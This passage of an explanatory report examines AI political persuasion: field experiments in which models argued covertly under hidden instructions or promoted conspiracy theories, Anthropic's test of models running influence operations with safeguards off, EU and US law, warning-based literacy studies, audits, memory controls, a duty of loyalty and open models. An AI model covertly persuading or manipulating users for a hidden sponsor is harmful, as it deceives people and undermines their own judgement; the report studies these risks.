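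These figures cover requests that look like abuse, but persuasion often doesn't. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the two models that argued covertly about basic income in the field experiment, following hidden instructions from Velez and colleagues. They were academics with ethical clearance and participants who had agreed to take part, but a political consultant could write the same instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 also promoted conspiracy theories when researchers told it to. Company rules seem to stop crude election abuse fairly well, but they have not reliably stopped paying customers from instructing a model to argue for one side.

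### Whether developers still test for persuasion

Large developers publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they look for in new models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered persuasion when it was first published in 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address it through the Model Spec, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. One example of such testing is its researchers' study of Gemini 3 Pro, which involved more than 10,000 people.

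In early 2026 Anthropic tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run a whole influence operation without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task when their safeguards were on. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 each completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic thinks they would still need substantial human direction. The test measures how much labour a propagandist could save, which was Kokotajlo's concern. None of these tests followed people through months of conversation, which would be necessary to measure what Barnes and Amodei fear.

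### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and, in a separate clause, systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

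Besides manipulation, a prosecutor relying on the first clause would have to show that the technique seriously impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that frightened a man in debt into taking a ruinous loan might meet these conditions. One that shifted his vote on a local tax probably would not, because a single vote rarely does anyone significant harm. The Act also counts harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that swaying a whole election qualifies.

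EU rules on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, may be more useful in elections and referendums. Political advertisements must carry a label naming who paid for them. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if those people provided the data themselves and agreed to its use for political advertising. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions. If the baker's town were in the EU and a campaign paid her assistant's maker to bring up the charge for drivers, the remark would need a label. The assistant could not use what she had told it about her vans to target her unless she had specifically agreed to that. The rules fit less well where nobody pays and the slant comes from the developer's own choices.

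US state laws mostly require disclosure. Campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant, according to NPR, and New Jersey was considering a similar rule in July 2026. Companion chatbot laws in New York and California require reminders in some circumstances that the chatbot is not human, as well as a procedure for users who may harm themselves. Neither law covers the political opinions a chatbot expresses. A direct ban on AI persuasion would be hard to defend in court because the Constitution strongly protects political speech.

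Since 2025, Utah has required mental health chatbots to identify any advertisement in a conversation and disclose who sponsored it. It also bars their makers from using what a person types to target advertisements. These rules address the risk that a chatbot will use intimate knowledge of someone to persuade them on behalf of a hidden sponsor, but they cover only chatbots that offer something like therapy.

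### Telling people what they are dealing with

Most of these disclosure rules require only that people be told they are talking to a machine, which made no difference to persuasion in the labelling experiment by Gallegos and colleagues.

Warning people that a model may have been prompted to persuade them seems to work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a language model, some participants read a few sentences explaining that such models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second. Both models usually argued against participants' existing views.

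The warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. That figure is an average of percentages, so small reductions count for a lot where the AI had moved people only slightly. On a 100-point scale, the reduction was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift among people who saw no warning. It is therefore safer to say that the warnings reduced persuasion by between a quarter and a half than to say they halved it. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would take, but this gave them no clear extra protection.

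Trust in AI in general did not fall significantly after the warning, which matters because chatbots are often right. A less careful warning can do harm. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a claim of political bias weakened the effect of ChatGPT's corrections.

| What people learned beforehand | What the AI was doing | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message (Gallegos and colleagues) | Arguing for a policy | None found |
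| The AI would try to change their minds (Costello and colleagues) | Correcting a conspiracy theory | 17%, possibly chance |
| The AI was biased against their party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Correcting an economic misconception | 28% |
| AI can have motives and be one-sided (Orchinik and Rand) | Arguing against a political view | 48%, or about 25% in points |

The four studies differ too much to rank strictly, but they suggest that lawmakers have chosen the least effective notice. Requiring campaign chatbots to open with "I have been told to persuade you" would be no more of a burden than requiring "I am an AI". Orchinik and Rand have not yet tested whether their warning also weakens accurate corrections. They also measured opinions straight after a single conversation, so the warning might wear off for someone who has used the same helpful assistant for a year. A company that was secretly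 steering its users would also not want to warn them.

### Audits and control over memory

Outside audits like the one at Princeton can catch some of what companies don't disclose. Companies have made other checks easier by releasing tests, including Anthropic's for political even-handedness, on which Opus 4.7 scored 95%, and OpenAI's for how well its models follow the Model Spec.

Both sets of tests examine models rather than the products people use. OpenAI says that custom instructions, memory and other features also affect what people see, and that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. An auditor can compare a product's answers with memory on and off, as the Princeton team did. Without access to the company's records, however, the auditor can't tell whether a slant came from training, hidden instructions or a website. xAI took a small step towards such access when it published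 Grok's instructions after the Grok episode, but readers have to trust that the company publishes all of them.

Users can restrict personalisation by deleting memories or turning memory off. This protects their privacy but probably does little to limit persuasion, because in most trials personal information added little to an AI's persuasiveness, and people reveal much of it again as they talk.

Users also need to notice when an assistant draws on what it has stored. Mowshowitz summarises several new pages in the Model Spec as saying that ChatGPT should use context and past conversations silently or naturally where it can, without exposing private details. This makes conversation smoother, since few people want every answer to mention their debts. But it also makes it harder for the baker to tell that an answer about the charge for drivers was written for someone who owns vans. A small link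 showing which memories had shaped an answer would let her check without interrupting the conversation.

### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would change what companies owe their users instead of regulating each persuasion technique. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose barring companies that people trust with personal information from using it, or designing their products, against those people's best interests. Jack Balkin had earlier made a related argument, comparing such companies to doctors and lawyers, who may not exploit the secrets they learn from patients and clients.

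Such a duty would avoid some of the difficulties of defining manipulation. If an assistant recommended a van insurer because the insurer had paid for it, a court could ask whose interests the recommendation served, without having to decide whether it had bypassed the baker's judgement. The court could ask the same question about a remark that a campaign had paid for, even if the remark was true. OpenAI's promise to put users' benefit ahead of revenue already resembles a duty of loyalty, but the company wrote it and can withdraw it.

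In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen criticise the idea. A company's directors already owe a duty to its shareholders, and if the company makes its money from advertising, that duty will often conflict with the new duty to users. They suspect courts would interpret the new duty loosely enough to leave the business model alone. They were writing about social media companies. The objection is weaker for an assistant that people pay for, but applies in full to one that depends on advertising.

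It is also unclear what loyalty to a voter requires. The charge for drivers would cost the baker money, but she may also care about her children's lungs. If her assistant decides which matters more to her, it makes a judgement that belongs to her. The new Model Spec tries to avoid this in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The model should raise considerations that might change the user's mind, such as that she may regret sending an angry email, but should not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made. A court might find it easier to enforce a narrower duty that forbids a company to serve anyone else's interests in secret and leaves the user to work out her own.

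A duty of loyalty would not apply to a candidate's chatbot, because it openly works for the candidate. The duty also would not protect the cyclist across the street if the baker's assistant loyally helped her spread a misleading claim about him.

### Models that anyone can run

Many capable models are open, and once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer can't see the conversations or withdraw access. Meta's policy for its open Llama models forbids disinformation, for example, but Meta can't monitor how people use their copies.

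| Limit | Whether it reaches a chatbot built on an open model |
|---|---|
| Developer's monitoring and account bans | No |
| Refusals trained into the model | Only until someone retrains it |
| User control over memory | Only if whoever runs the chatbot offers it |
| Disclosure laws, the EU ban and any duty of loyalty | In principle, but authorities have to find whoever runs it |
| Outside audits | Only if auditors know it exists and can use it |
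| Warnings that teach people to be wary | Yes |

The AI Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but its bans on certain practices still apply to them. These bans help if the operator is a company with an office in Europe, but much less if it is an anonymous group abroad. Warnings are the only limit in the table that does not need the operator's cooperation, because they work on the user.

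Open models can also be persuasive. The second model in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues was DeepSeek V3.2, which is open, and researchers in the British experiments made a model small enough for a laptop about as persuasive as an early version of GPT-4o. But an operator also needs an audience. ChatGPT and Meta AI already have people's attention and, increasingly, their history, while a covert group has to attract each user from scratch. The companies with the most influence are therefore also the easiest to regulate. Text messages partly solve the problem of finding an audience, since anyone with a list of phone numbers can start a conversation, and Santalucia's figures suggest that up to 20 people in every 1,000 will continue it.
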